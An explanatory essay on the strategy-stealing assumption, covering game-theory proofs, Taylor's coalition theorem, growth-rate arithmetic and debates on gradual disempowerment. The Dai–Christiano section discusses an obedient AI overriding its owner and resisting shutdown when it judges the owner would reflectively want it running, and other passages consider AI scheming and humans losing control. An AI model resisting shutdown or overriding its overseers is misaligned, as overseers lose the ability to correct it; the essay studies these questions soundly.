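# The strategy-stealing assumption and whether human-centered AI owners can match growth maximizers

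## What it means to copy a rival's strategy

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that, in a world with capable AI, whatever plan a rival uses to gain lasting influence, a human group of about the same size has an equivalent plan that gains about as much. If this is right, people who want resources for the sake of human lives are at no disadvantage, because they can gather resources as fast as anyone and decide later how to use them. If it is wrong, people who care about others may be left with a shrinking share of influence, even if AI does exactly what people ask.

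An AI's *owner* is the person or group whose instructions it follows, and an *obedient AI* does what its owner intends (the research literature usually writes "principal" and "intent-aligned"). A *human-centered owner* wants resources for people's lives and wishes, now or later. A *growth maximizer* is an owner who puts everything into gaining more resources and values nothing that slows this. Researchers disagree about whether a human-centered owner can keep up with a growth maximizer if their AIs are equally capable.

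Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He was considering a different rival, unaligned AI, which has aims its makers never meant to give it. Suppose such AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. One might hope that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources end up, on average, serving things humans like. That hope is reasonable if every human group with the same resources as the AI can capture, in Christiano's words, "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future".

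*Flexible influence* means money, power or other resources that the holder can decide how to use later. A billion dollars in an index fund is flexible, but not once it has been spent on a cathedral. Christiano specifies flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An obedient AI therefore needs a more open-ended instruction than "start a car company". Christiano gives one in a comment under the post: gain influence that I can use to get what I want, and make sure that I stay in control of it.

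In the comments under Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether "assumption" meant a premise or a goal to work towards. Christiano answered that it was a premise for other arguments, such as an argument that a particular AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai then objected that people, including Christiano, were confusing the narrow claim about influence with a stronger one, that a similar amount of influence would be enough for an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim could fail even if the narrow one held, because people might keep 99 per cent of everything and use it badly.

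### The proof about board games

Christiano borrowed the term "strategy-stealing" from the mathematics of two-player games without chance or hidden information. John Nash used the original argument on Hex, a game in which Red and Blue take turns coloring hexagonal cells on a symmetric board. Red wins by making an unbroken path from top to bottom, and Blue wins by making one from left to right. When the board is full, exactly one player has such a path, so the game can't end in a draw.

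*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives a short proof that the first player has a winning strategy in Hex. Suppose the second player had one instead. The first player could then color any cell, pretend to be the second player, and follow that strategy, mirrored to suit the board. If the strategy calls for a cell the first player already holds, they can color any other empty cell. An extra cell of one's own color never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win, which contradicts the assumption that the second player had a winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have one.

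In Chomp, which Bodwin and Grossman also describe, the first player steals the second player's move more literally. The board is a chocolate bar with poison in the top right square. Players take turns picking a square and eating it along with everything below and to the left, and whoever eats the poison loses. Suppose the first player eats only the bottom-left square. Either that wins, or the second player has a winning reply. Any reply would have eaten the bottom-left square too, so the first player could have opened with it and reached the same position.

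Both games are *symmetric*, meaning here that an action has the same effect whichever player takes it. Small departures from this ruin the proof. In chess, every legal move sometimes makes a player's position worse, so a free opening move might do harm. Go would avoid that problem because it allows passing, but modern rules usually give the second player compensation points, so the two sides no longer need the same score on the board to win.

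No player in these proofs actually copies another, because the strategy that the first player would steal does not exist. Proving that it does not exist provides no information about how to win.

### An equally good plan, not an imitation

The AI version keeps the intuition about symmetry but little else. Many parties act at once, and they end with shares of influence instead of a win or a loss. The formal support comes from a theorem on large coalitions in Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which applies to a much simpler setting than the real world.

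The strategy-stealing assumption claims only that for each plan open to the rival, some plan open to a human group of the same size would gain about as much. This is weaker than claiming that literal imitation wins. Suppose a growth maximizer quietly buys most of the world's supply of a metal that chipmakers need, and an owner who notices starts buying a month later at ten times the price. The late copy is a bad plan, but the owner could have bought early or spent the same money on a substitute. Refuting the assumption would require showing that no plan open to the owner would have done as well, which a failed attempt at imitation does not show.

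The same goes for a surprise attack, which humans can't copy by striking first a week later. Their counterpart might be a defense or an alliance that takes as many resources as the attack did. There may also be no counterpart, in which case the assumption fails for that contest, so it has to be checked case by case.

Christiano expects the strategy-stealing assumption to hold in general. The argument starts from two things that determine the long-run future: which outcomes are possible, and how much weight different preferences carry in choosing among them. With the major exception of extinction, Christiano thinks present decisions barely affect which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Settling space sooner would bring in somewhat more resources, but present choices change the date by only decades, while the relevant astronomical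 events take billions of years.

An outcome is efficient if no alternative would suit every party better. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to bargain toward efficient outcomes over time, since otherwise they would be failing to make changes that all of them wanted. He concedes that this is not obvious and that bargaining can break down. If bargaining succeeds, the remaining conflict is over which efficient outcome the parties get, and that depends on how much weight each party's preferences carry.

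Influence comes largely from resources, and a plan for gathering resources rarely depends on what they will be used for. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an owner who wants to fill it with happy people both need energy, factories and computers first. Christiano writes that an obedient AI can follow the paperclip AI's business plan exactly, but put the money in the owner's bank account. The owner has no reason to start creating happy people while the rival is still expanding.

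The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is the most persuasive of the three for ordinary commerce, where a factory can be profitable whoever owns it. The step gets weaker as gathering resources becomes harder to separate from using them. Some plans harm the people the owner wants the money for. The writers Carl Shulman and Joe Carlsmith have also considered "locusts", value systems whose only aim is to expand and consume as fast as possible, and which therefore never reach the stage of spending on anything else.

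### What a minority cannot copy

Some plans work by giving influence to other people. For example, an owner might prefer to do business with people who share their values, so that the whole group prospers. A rival can copy this only if the rival's values are at least as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies but not the other way around, and he treats this as the main built-in limit of the assumption.

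Other plans don't involve gathering resources. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules in which a clever maneuver favors one set of values and the other side has no equivalent. In this case, copying may be possible only for a whole group, which could set up a different parliament with fairer rules, but he is unsure even of that.

The limit favors human-centered owners as long as they hold most of the influence. But influence here depends on resources, so they would be the minority if a few growth maximizers owned most of the computers, even if most people wanted humane outcomes.

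Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough that one can basically act as if it were, and then study the ways it might fail. Of the eleven he lists, he considers the failure to build obedient AI the most important, because a plan that begins "build a very smart AI" is useless to humans if every very smart AI would pursue paperclips. He adds that a large human coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying its strategy.

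Some alignment researchers conclude the opposite from the same list, that an assumption with eleven exceptions doesn't count as an approximation. Christiano allows for this view, since he calls the assumption a plausible default that one might abandon after finding enough failures. How many is enough depends on the size of each failure, which can't be determined just by listing them.

### From unaligned AI to rival owners

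Human labor is likely to lose its market value long before any of this is settled. Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues that human values need not lose as a result, because labor is distinct from both the values that direct it and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents value. If a machine guards better than any person, the guard loses the job, but the children are safer than before.

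Today the same person usually does the work, has their own reasons for doing it, and gets much of the benefit. Capable AI separates these roles. Carlsmith expects that, at the limit of technology, biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. Humans' values could still compete if AI earns and fights on their behalf and then gives them the proceeds. He finds this picture odd in several ways but thinks its core is sound.

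The separation also distinguishes two handicaps. The first is the difficulty of pointing an AI at what its owner wants, which better alignment techniques could remove. The second remains however faithfully the AI obeys, because it comes from what the owner wants. An owner who refuses to lie, or who must keep fragile people alive, passes up some moves. A want that uses up resources or rules out profitable actions in this way is a *costly value*.

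In 2019 the question was mainly whether humans could compete with AI that did not serve them. By 2025 researchers were arguing about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will slowly lose influence, without any coup, as machines replace them in the economy, culture and government. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes from that debate, gives a reply similar to the strategy-stealing argument. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and obedient AI can invest it for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from cheaply made copies may push their pay down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. On this view, humanity as a whole stays in charge, and the danger is that a few people end up owning nearly everything.

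Jan Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, objects that if every citizen has an obedient AI, corporations and states will have them too, probably with far more computing power. For illustration, Kulveit divides today's power to act into 60 per cent for individual humans, 20 per cent for corporations and 20 per cent for states.

These two positions are more similar than they look. Both assume that AIs obey their owners, and in both the rival is another owner, whether a tycoon, a firm or a government. The usual answer to unaligned AI, which is to align it, doesn't help here because the growth maximizer's AI is already aligned with the growth maximizer.

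### What a difference in growth does to shares

This kind of influence depends on each side's share of the total. If both sides grow at the same rate, whether 2 per cent a year or 200, their shares stay the same, even if one side starts with only 1 per cent.

Now let the rival grow slightly faster. Say the majority starts with 99 units and grows at rate g, while the rival starts with 1 unit and grows at rate g + d, both compounded continuously. After t years the rival's holdings, divided by the majority's, come to

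e^(dt) / 99

The common rate g cancels out, so the rival draws level when e^(dt) reaches 99, which takes ln(99)/d years, or about 4.6/d. That is roughly 460 years if the rival's growth rate is one percentage point higher (d = 0.01) and 46 years if it is ten points higher.

| Rival's lead in growth, points a year | Years until it draws level | Rival's share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1% |
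| 1 | 460 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 92 | 60% |
| 10 | 46 | 99.6% |

The starting share matters less than one might expect, because the time a rival needs depends on the logarithm of that share. A rival that begins with 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent needs another 230 years if its annual growth rate is one percentage point higher, and only another 23 if it is ten points higher. From an even start, the gap widens very fast. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an investor with $100 accidentally gives half of it to a competing firm that triples its money every year while the investor only doubles it. By the tenth year the firm holds 98 per cent of their combined wealth.

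A one-time loss does less damage than a cost that recurs every year and lowers the rate of growth. If the majority spends half of its holdings on a festival and afterwards grows as fast as the rival, the rival's share rises from 1 per cent to about 2 and stays there. A human-centered owner can therefore absorb several such losses.

Even a recurring cost takes time to let the rival catch up, and growth may end first. If the rival's growth rate is a fiftieth higher than the majority's, at 3.06 per cent a year against 3, catching up takes some 7,700 years. If AI raises the majority's rate to 100 per cent a year and the rival keeps the same proportional edge, it takes 230 years. In both cases the majority's holdings would have to multiply by about 10^100 in the meantime, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms, so growth would end before the rival caught up. If the rival's growth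 rate is 50 per cent higher than the majority's, though, it catches up by the time the majority's holdings have grown 10,000-fold, which is far easier to imagine.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a lasting gap could come from trade-offs between growth and safety or ethics. The most reckless companies and countries would grow faster, and conscientious ones may lower their standards to keep up. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar idea. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave more to humans lose ground to those that leave less, and one insufficiently aligned AI with some resources is enough to reduce the human share to a baseline. In this model, what the AIs hand over to humans adds nothing to their growth. Christiano's flexible influence amounts to an owner telling the AI to reinvest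 nearly everything and pay out later, so the AI hands over very little in the meantime.

The model also has a condition under which the generous AIs survive: a defector must expect penalties at least as large as the share that the others leave to humans. If they leave a fifth, a defector who keeps that fifth must expect to lose at least a fifth. A majority can impose the penalty most easily while it is still a majority. If its rival starts at 1 per cent, it has more than four centuries to do so when the rival's annual growth rate is one percentage point higher, but less than fifty years when it is ten points higher.

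## Ninety-nine human groups against one rival

Christiano's hope that people with 99 per cent of the world's resources can keep 99 per cent of the future rests on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* examines how much of a fixed prize a group can be sure of getting when it knows little about the world it competes in. A large majority can be sure of a share roughly proportional to its size, but a minority can't be sure of getting anything.

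### The theorem

In a *unit-sum game* the payoffs always add up to one, so one side gains only what another loses. Taylor's version has any number of players, who each submit an action and receive a non-negative share of a prize. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on a fact about the world that no player can change and some may not know. Taylor's example is the color of the sun. The game must also be symmetric, like Hex, which means that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares and nobody else's share changes.

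Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy assigns a probability to each combination of its members' actions, so the members can coordinate their random choices. For example, they can share one coin toss and all choose red on heads or blue on tails.

Taylor uses a guessing game to show why a minority has no guarantee. Each of 100 players picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. Suppose 51 of them secretly agree on a randomly chosen number. Their number is certain to be the most popular, and each of the other 49 has one chance in a thousand of picking it. Whatever the 49 do, the 51 take at least 99.9 per cent of the prize on average.

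Now suppose that humans outnumber a rival coalition and know its policy. They divide their own players into as many groups of the rival's size as they can. Call the number of groups k. Each group plays the rival's policy, tossing its own coins, and any players who don't fit into a group do whatever they like. The rival and the k groups now have the same number of members and the same policy, and the rules take no notice of who is who, so all of them expect the same share. Since k + 1 equal shares can't add up to more than one, the rival expects at most

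1/(k + 1)

of the prize. The humans expect the rest, which is at least k/(k + 1).

If 99 human players face one rival, the humans can form 99 groups of the rival's size and are sure of 99 per cent. With 60 humans against 40 rivals, the humans can form only one group of 40, with 20 players left over, and are sure of only half.

| Rival's share of the players | Human groups of that size | Most the rival can expect |
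|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1% |
| 3% | 32 | 3.03% |
| 15% | 5 | 16.7% |
| 30% | 2 | 33.3% |
| 34% | 1 | 50% |
| 40% | 1 | 50% |

The spare players hurt the humans very little when the rival is small, but a great deal when it has slightly more than a third of the players.

The guarantee is an average. If one player takes everything, "99 per cent" means a 99 per cent chance of the whole prize and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Someone who would much rather have a certain 90 per cent will find that less reassuring than a secure 99 per cent share.

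Taylor also considered spying. In the guessing game, the 51 players win because nobody else knows their number. If one of them reveals it, all 100 players pick it and the 49 get 49 per cent. A small coalition probably finds it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, so a majority shouldn't rely on a secret that all its members share. The splitting argument doesn't require such a secret, because the groups toss their coins separately. Each secret stays within a group no larger than the rival, which has to keep the same kind of secret itself.

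A shared secret can still help the side that has one. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) compares coalitions that randomize together with coalitions that randomize separately when they team up against one player in a symmetric zero-sum game. The lone player never does better against a coalition that randomizes together, and cannot guarantee more than breaking even against either kind.

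### A pair that beats a trio

Stuart Armstrong, also an alignment researcher, found that a majority sometimes has to lose a symmetric zero-sum game. He had at first thought the theorem amounted to saying that it never does. (Subtracting an equal share from every player turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one.) The result for 60 against 40 may therefore not be just a weakness of the proof, even though it might seem that a cleverer majority could find a use for its 20 spare players.

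The simplest version, which the forum user cousin_it suggested, has five players. Each picks red or blue. Those who picked the more common color pay 1 each, and the others split the money equally.

Two of the players form a pair, and one picks red and the other blue. The other three form a trio, and they may even see the pair's choices before making their own. If all three pick blue, the pair's red player gains 4 and each of the four blue players loses 1, so the pair gains 3 and the trio loses 3. If two of the trio pick blue and one picks red, the three blue players lose 1 each and the two red players gain 1.5 each. The pair then gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the trio loses 0.5. The results are the same with the colors swapped, so the trio always loses at least 0.5.

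To convert this into a unit-sum game, Armstrong adds 1 to each player's payoff and divides by five. The trio then gets (3 − 0.5)/5, or half the prize, although it makes up 60 per cent of the players. Taylor's theorem guarantees a 60 per cent majority half the prize, and this example shows that no better guarantee is possible.

Two members of the trio can copy the pair by picking red and blue, and together they also gain 0.5. But the third member loses 1 whatever color they pick. Armstrong notes that the first two could agree to keep their gain and leave the third with the loss. A majority's guarantee therefore applies to the majority as a whole, and some of its members may do better by breaking it up.

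Armstrong generalized the game by offering as many colors as the minority has members. With 34 players against 66, the 34 pick 34 different colors, and the 66 lose at least 16 in total. After rescaling, the 66 get at most (66 − 16)/100, which is again half. The same construction matches Taylor's bound for every size of majority.

The trio lost because its odd number of members couldn't split evenly between the two colors, not because it was a majority. With seven players and two colors, a coalition of four can put two members on each color. The other three can then do no better than lose two thirds, and the four get 67 per cent of the rescaled prize with only 57 per cent of the players.

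The counterexample matters little for Christiano's purposes, because a rival with 1 per cent has almost nothing to gain from leftovers. It would be more worrying if one firm or government held 40 per cent.

### Equal resources in different hands

The theorem is correct, so any doubt about applying it must concern its premises. The first premise is symmetry. If each player represents 1 per cent of the world's resources, the rival must be able to do exactly what any human group can do with its 1 per cent.

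Every human group is as large as the rival, so economies of scale don't interfere with this, but differences in what the groups own do. A rival with data centers beside a cheap power plant and a human group with farmland of the same market value may be equally rich today but have very different prospects when demand for computing rises sharply. The group also has to be as well organized as the rival. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, most of whom have never met, whereas an AI with a single aim can start on its plan at once.

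Taylor also points out that an action in the game is a label such as "red", which means the same thing for everybody, while in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one has. Taylor suggests treating each action as a method for turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, but doesn't know how to infer the method from watching somebody else's plan.

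Another of cousin_it's games shows how copying can go wrong. Five people each choose a partner, and anyone whose choice isn't returned pays a dollar to each of the others. Players 1 and 2 choose each other. If players 3 and 4 copy those moves literally, they choose players 2 and 1, and players 3, 4 and 5 together lose 6 dollars to the first two. If players 3 and 4 understand that the method is to choose someone who will choose you back, they choose each other, and the three lose only 2 dollars. The game isn't symmetric by Taylor's definition, because "choose player 2" is a different move for each person who makes it. Most business plans are like this. Another firm can use a plan like "buy the mine next to our smelter" only after someone has worked out why it made sense.

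### Knowing the rival's policy

The proof also assumes that the humans choose their policy after learning the rival's. They have to know the odds of each move the rival might make, but not which move it will make.

If the humans know every relevant fact about the world, they don't need this. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-sided games with a fixed total payoff, implies that in a finite game they have a single policy that gives them the same guarantee whatever the rival does. But that policy may require the whole majority to act on a shared secret, which spies could again expose.

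The rival can do better if it knows something the humans don't. Suppose the prize is split equally among the players who correctly pick the sun's color from a list of ten, and only the rival, one player in 100, has seen the sun. If the other 99 spread their guesses evenly, nine or ten of them will be right, and the rival will get 9 or 10 per cent of the prize instead of 1. If all 99 guess the same color, they will probably be wrong, and the rival will get everything. But if they find out that the rival is going to answer "yellow", they can all answer "yellow" and hold it to 1 per cent without having seen the sun.

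Taylor had this use in mind. If most powerful AI systems served human values, they could secure a large part of the universe by copying the plans of agents with good initial beliefs about it, even if they lacked such beliefs themselves.

Real competitors tend to hide such plans. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* imagines a hedge fund that loses a tenth of its million dollars to a competitor and divides the rest among nine small funds, each meant to copy whatever the competitor does. The example uses Taylor's arithmetic, but the nine funds may never find out what the competitor is doing.

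Christiano answered a similar objection from Wei Dai by saying that an obedient AI wouldn't need to watch the rival, because it would use whatever procedure the rival had used to find its plan. In the example, the AI would go and look at the sun. This answer works as long as the humans' AI is equally capable and has the same access to the world. But it requires the majority to be able to discover what the rival discovered, which loses part of the appeal of Taylor's theorem, where the majority could be safe even if it was ignorant.

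### When the prize can shrink

Part of the theorem holds without the unit-sum premise. If 99 human groups copy the rival in a symmetric game, each still expects to get as much as the rival, but the total to be divided may be smaller. If everyone builds up arms and this uses up half the world's wealth, the humans end with 99 per cent of what remains, or 49.5 per cent of the original wealth.

Carlsmith treats waste of this kind as a separate and easier problem than the failure of strategy-stealing. Everyone in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so everyone has a reason to agree on limits. The waste affects who wins only when some parties mind it more than others. An owner who can't bear to lose half of everything will stop copying at some point, while a rival who doesn't mind the loss will continue.

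Lukas Finnveden, in a comment under Christiano's post, sorted most of Christiano's eleven failures by their cause. One cause is that some goals may make influence easier to gather. It may be easier to build AIs and institutions that pursue goals whose success is easy to measure, and easier for a group to unite around a simple goal than a complicated one. Some values may also be easier to argue for. Finnveden also puts human frailty under this cause, to the extent that an AI has to keep people alive and unmanipulated to learn what they eventually want.

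Other failures arise because the contest isn't zero-sum. A party can threaten to destroy things, or may be willing to shrink the total so that others have less. Small groups may also leave large ones to pay for things that benefit everybody, such as a lower risk of extinction. The small groups get the same safety without spending their money, so their share grows.

Finnveden's remaining cause is that people want things besides long-run influence. Among many other things, they want to stay alive and to stay in touch with the rest of the world without going insane. Two items on Christiano's list fit none of Finnveden's causes: the drift of values from one generation to the next, and the strange incentives that might arise if our civilization were a simulation.

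A goal that makes influence easier to gather breaks Taylor's symmetry, because equal resources then accomplish different amounts. If humans want things other than future influence, the effect is more like removing some of their players from the game. Christiano describes an AI that has 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends everything on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The humans then compete with 9.9 per cent of the world's resources against the AI's 1 per cent, and the AI ends up with nearly a tenth of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority might recover by taxing savers.

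### The dispute over a fixed total

Wei Dai has since complained that the strategy-stealing assumption has too much standing among AI safety researchers, since the world, and technological races in particular, are obviously not zero-sum. Another commenter agreed, adding that people often cite it as if it were a theorem, although Christiano stated it hesitantly. They are right on this narrow point, because Taylor's proof concerns a game with a fixed prize and interchangeable players, and Christiano wrote that he had no clean argument for the wider claim.

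Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had cited as an example, replied that the contest would be mostly unit-sum if alignment were almost completely solved, at least for people who care mainly about the very long run. Such people want resources, most of which are in space, and the amount there is nearly fixed. Greenblatt allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

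Dai doubts that the amount is fixed in any useful sense. Settlers might burn much of what they own to reach the next galaxy first, as both sides do in a small model of Dai's. War could also destroy a large part of the total. Dai argues that even if war never breaks out, a party willing to risk it can make threats that a more altruistic party can't. Value might also grow faster than resources do. If a civilization could get more than twice as much value from two black holes as from one, dividing the universe evenly would waste some of its potential value.

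Greenblatt expects the losses from a race through space to be small. A tiny fraction of available resources may be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, in which case using more would gain very little. Greenblatt also expects negotiation to be fairly easy, because few parties are likely to value expansion for its own sake. Greenblatt was not very confident about the physics and had not looked into it seriously.

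Dai's answer to the point about negotiation is stronger than the point about waste. Even if negotiation prevents all destruction, the more cautious side could still come off worse. In Dai's example, two players are in a race and each can press a risky button. The more cautious player gives up at the start, so no one presses it, but the outcome still depends on who was prepared to take the risk. Greenblatt's fixed total would therefore have to hold for the threats the parties can make as well as for what they end up doing, which is much harder to believe.

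Others in the discussion defended the assumption as a baseline. Some contests are close to zero-sum, and for those that aren't, it helps to identify why and estimate how much it matters. One commenter had the impression that people who invoke strategy-stealing usually do this rather than assume that it holds. The same commenter counted only two of Christiano's eleven failures as coming from payoffs that don't add up to one, so most of the list would remain even if Greenblatt were right about space.

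## An owner who does not understand the winning plan

An owner can have an AI as capable as the rival's and still lose, if the AI avoids plans that the owner can't follow. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human player knows that the program is getting the better positions, but that doesn't help them find a good move. They can only fix this by letting an equally strong program of their own choose every move, with no aim except winning.

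### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

In the 2019 comments under Christiano's post, Dai argued that an AI which respects its owner's short-term wishes also respects the owner's mistakes. People plan badly compared with an ideal strategist. They may not realize that a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop will matter later. An AI that leaves these judgments to its owner will neglect such things, while a rival's AI that plans for itself will acquire them and exploit the owner's errors. Dai thought that this problem underlay many of the failures on Christiano's list, and that successful copying therefore should not be assumed by default.

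Christiano's answer was to give the AI an open-ended instruction to gain influence and keep the owner in control of that influence. He counts this as a short-term wish because it concerns the owner's position in the near future, even though the owner values that position mostly for what comes later. An AI with this instruction looks for plans that would help with many long-term goals. If the owner would expect the rival's resources to be more useful than their own, the owner wants the AI to gather the same resources.

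Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing had described a much more modest AI. In one example, the AI learns that its owner wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and it doesn't pursue very different aims for the sake of the owner's long-run values. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano said that the modest version described a step in training, where the AI isn't meant to surpass the person supervising it. He said the AI that people eventually used would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would reflect everything a rival AI knew about those resources.

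He added that the AI should interpret the owner's wishes as the owner would on reflection. An owner surrounded by superhuman AIs can't tell whether they are still in control, so their current opinion about it is of little use. The AI has to preserve what the owner would recognize as control if they understood the situation.

### What the answer needs, and who gets overruled

For this to work, owners must accept plans that they don't understand. Dai distinguished understanding a plan, which means grasping the reasons for it, from evaluating it, which only means taking part in a procedure that scores it. For example, the owner could ask other AIs to look for flaws, much as a patient gets a second opinion on an operation. An AI can't use a superhuman plan if its owner has to understand the plan, but it perhaps could if the owner only had to evaluate it. The owner would then rely on the AIs that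 checked the plan as well as the one that proposed it.

The AI must also predict the owner's reflection correctly. Dai pointed out that the AI might learn the wrong way to reflect, start from a mistaken picture of the owner's mind, or work out the wishes of the wrong person. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main risk to the approach was that it would not be.

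Even if the AI correctly predicts what its owner would want on reflection, acting on that prediction will sometimes displease the owner as they are now, because reflection is meant to change people's minds where they were wrong. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Dai objected that Christiano's AI might not be corrigible, because it would resist being switched off by its owner if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the owner would on reflection want it to keep running.

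Christiano expected that a well-calibrated AI would be right on average when it overrode its owner. But he acknowledged that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where they wouldn't prefer it on reflection, to protect against the AI's mistakes.

This concession may be less of a disadvantage than Dai's argument suggests. An off switch that the owner hardly ever uses barely reduces the AI's ability to compete, but an owner who vetoes every plan they can't explain will fall behind as the vetoes add up. The tension Dai identified is real, but its size depends on how often the owner interferes. The switch also can't help an owner who doesn't know when to use it.

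### When the AI is better at some goals than others

One half of Christiano's instruction is much easier to train for than the other. Developers can score an AI on how much money it makes, but they can't easily score it on whether its owner is still in control, which the owner has trouble seeing.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses "strategy-stealing" in a sense that fits this problem. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*, he applies the term to a single AI or training method instead of a contest between several parties. An AI is compatible with strategy-stealing if it is about equally good at pursuing any goal people might want to give it.

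Hubinger needs a way to compare goals as different as profit and world peace, so he uses percentiles. Imagine ranking every possible way of acting by how well it serves a goal, with simple ways of acting given more weight than complicated ones. Let q be the fraction for which a random pick from the top q of the ranking would do as well as the AI does. The AI's *optimization power* for that goal, measured in bits, is

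−log₂ q

An AI that does as well as a random pick from the best thousandth has about 10 bits, and one that does as well as a random pick from the best millionth has about 20. Hubinger's condition requires this number to vary little from goal to goal. An AI with 20 bits for profit and 10 for the public good would fail it.

Hubinger imagines an AI that faithfully tries to follow the instructions of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other aims, Pichai might give it a lot of power without realizing that those aims will lose out in the long run. Or he might realize it but have no choice, because other companies are using similar AIs. Hubinger thinks current training methods do produce AIs that are better at goals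 that are easy to measure.

Because money is flexible, Pichai could earn it first and spend it on his other aims later, but only if he still controls the money and AI has become good at those aims by then. A critic asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it has learned the rest. An owner could do that if there were no competitors. Otherwise, the owner would fall further behind the longer the AI took to learn the other goals.

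### Shareholders and their surplus

Many people already own things they don't understand. Shareholders rarely know what their companies do from day to day, and many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in theirs. People still buy shares because most of the companies' profits reach them.

Shareholders can tolerate this ignorance because they have other protections. *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* (Behar, 2026) lists the rights to vote for the board, to get information that bears on whether to buy or sell, and to raise concerns with management. Shareholders can also sell their shares, and can usually sue if managers steal from them. Behar's article is an opinion piece, and its main complaint is that the US government is taking shareholders' rights away. If so, owners who don't understand what is done for them depend heavily on the state's willingness to protect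 them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to run. Pay for labor has made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People have money to spend mainly because others need their work. Once AI does the work, companies and governments can prosper without keeping people well off. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to care what its citizens think.

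Competition would then discourage oversight, because AIs would choose investments and suppliers faster than anybody could check, and a company that insisted on strict human supervision would lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, neither of which requires any AI to disobey its designers. In the milder one, people remain rich but have less and less say, until almost all economic activity goes into computing for purposes that mean nothing to them. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

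But somebody has to receive the profits. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked how the shareholders were supposed to have lost their purchasing power. The commenter expected three conditions to hold:

- AIs would not lie outrageously to their makers or tamper with measurements.
- No powerful society would give AIs strong property rights before it was fairly confident of their values.
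- No war would break out that had a decent chance of destroying humanity.

Under these conditions, owners would still know what their AIs' actions led to and could use the AIs for other things. They could probably fund art or fill the world with happy lizards if they wanted to. The commenter was least sure of the first condition, and guessed perhaps a 20 per cent chance of AIs scheming against people and a 10 per cent chance of serious lying even without scheming.

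Tom Davidson, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that competition gives no reason for AIs to own capital themselves. An owner can compete by letting AIs make as much money as possible without oversight, then collecting it. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that all of them lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power even though alignment is solved, but guesses that they are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

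### Whether owning the profits means controlling them

One of the original paper's authors mostly agreed with the commenter's three conditions but didn't think they were enough. Companies can do great harm through ruthless optimization without lying outright. AIs might have no legal property rights and still make most of the decisions in practice, because owners who let them would get ahead. And when a chief executive discovers the company is doing something harmful to stay competitive, closing one department doesn't stop other companies from doing the same harmful thing.

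Kulveit's own answer to Davidson was that someone can collect income in an owner's name without giving the owner any say over it. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Centuries ago the king had a lot of influence over customs duties and could spend the money, but he has since lost both powers. Another commenter objected that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power knowing what might happen if they refused. On this reading, the example looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible concessions than a gradual loss of control.

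Kulveit had the stronger argument in the dispute about property rights. He argued that owners would depend more on the state if all their income came from capital. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. But the state's protection matters more to people who have no other source of income. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

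A participant on Kulveit's side reduced the disagreement to a contest between two teams of humans and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep the humans in charge. The more powerful team survives. The participant predicted that Team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

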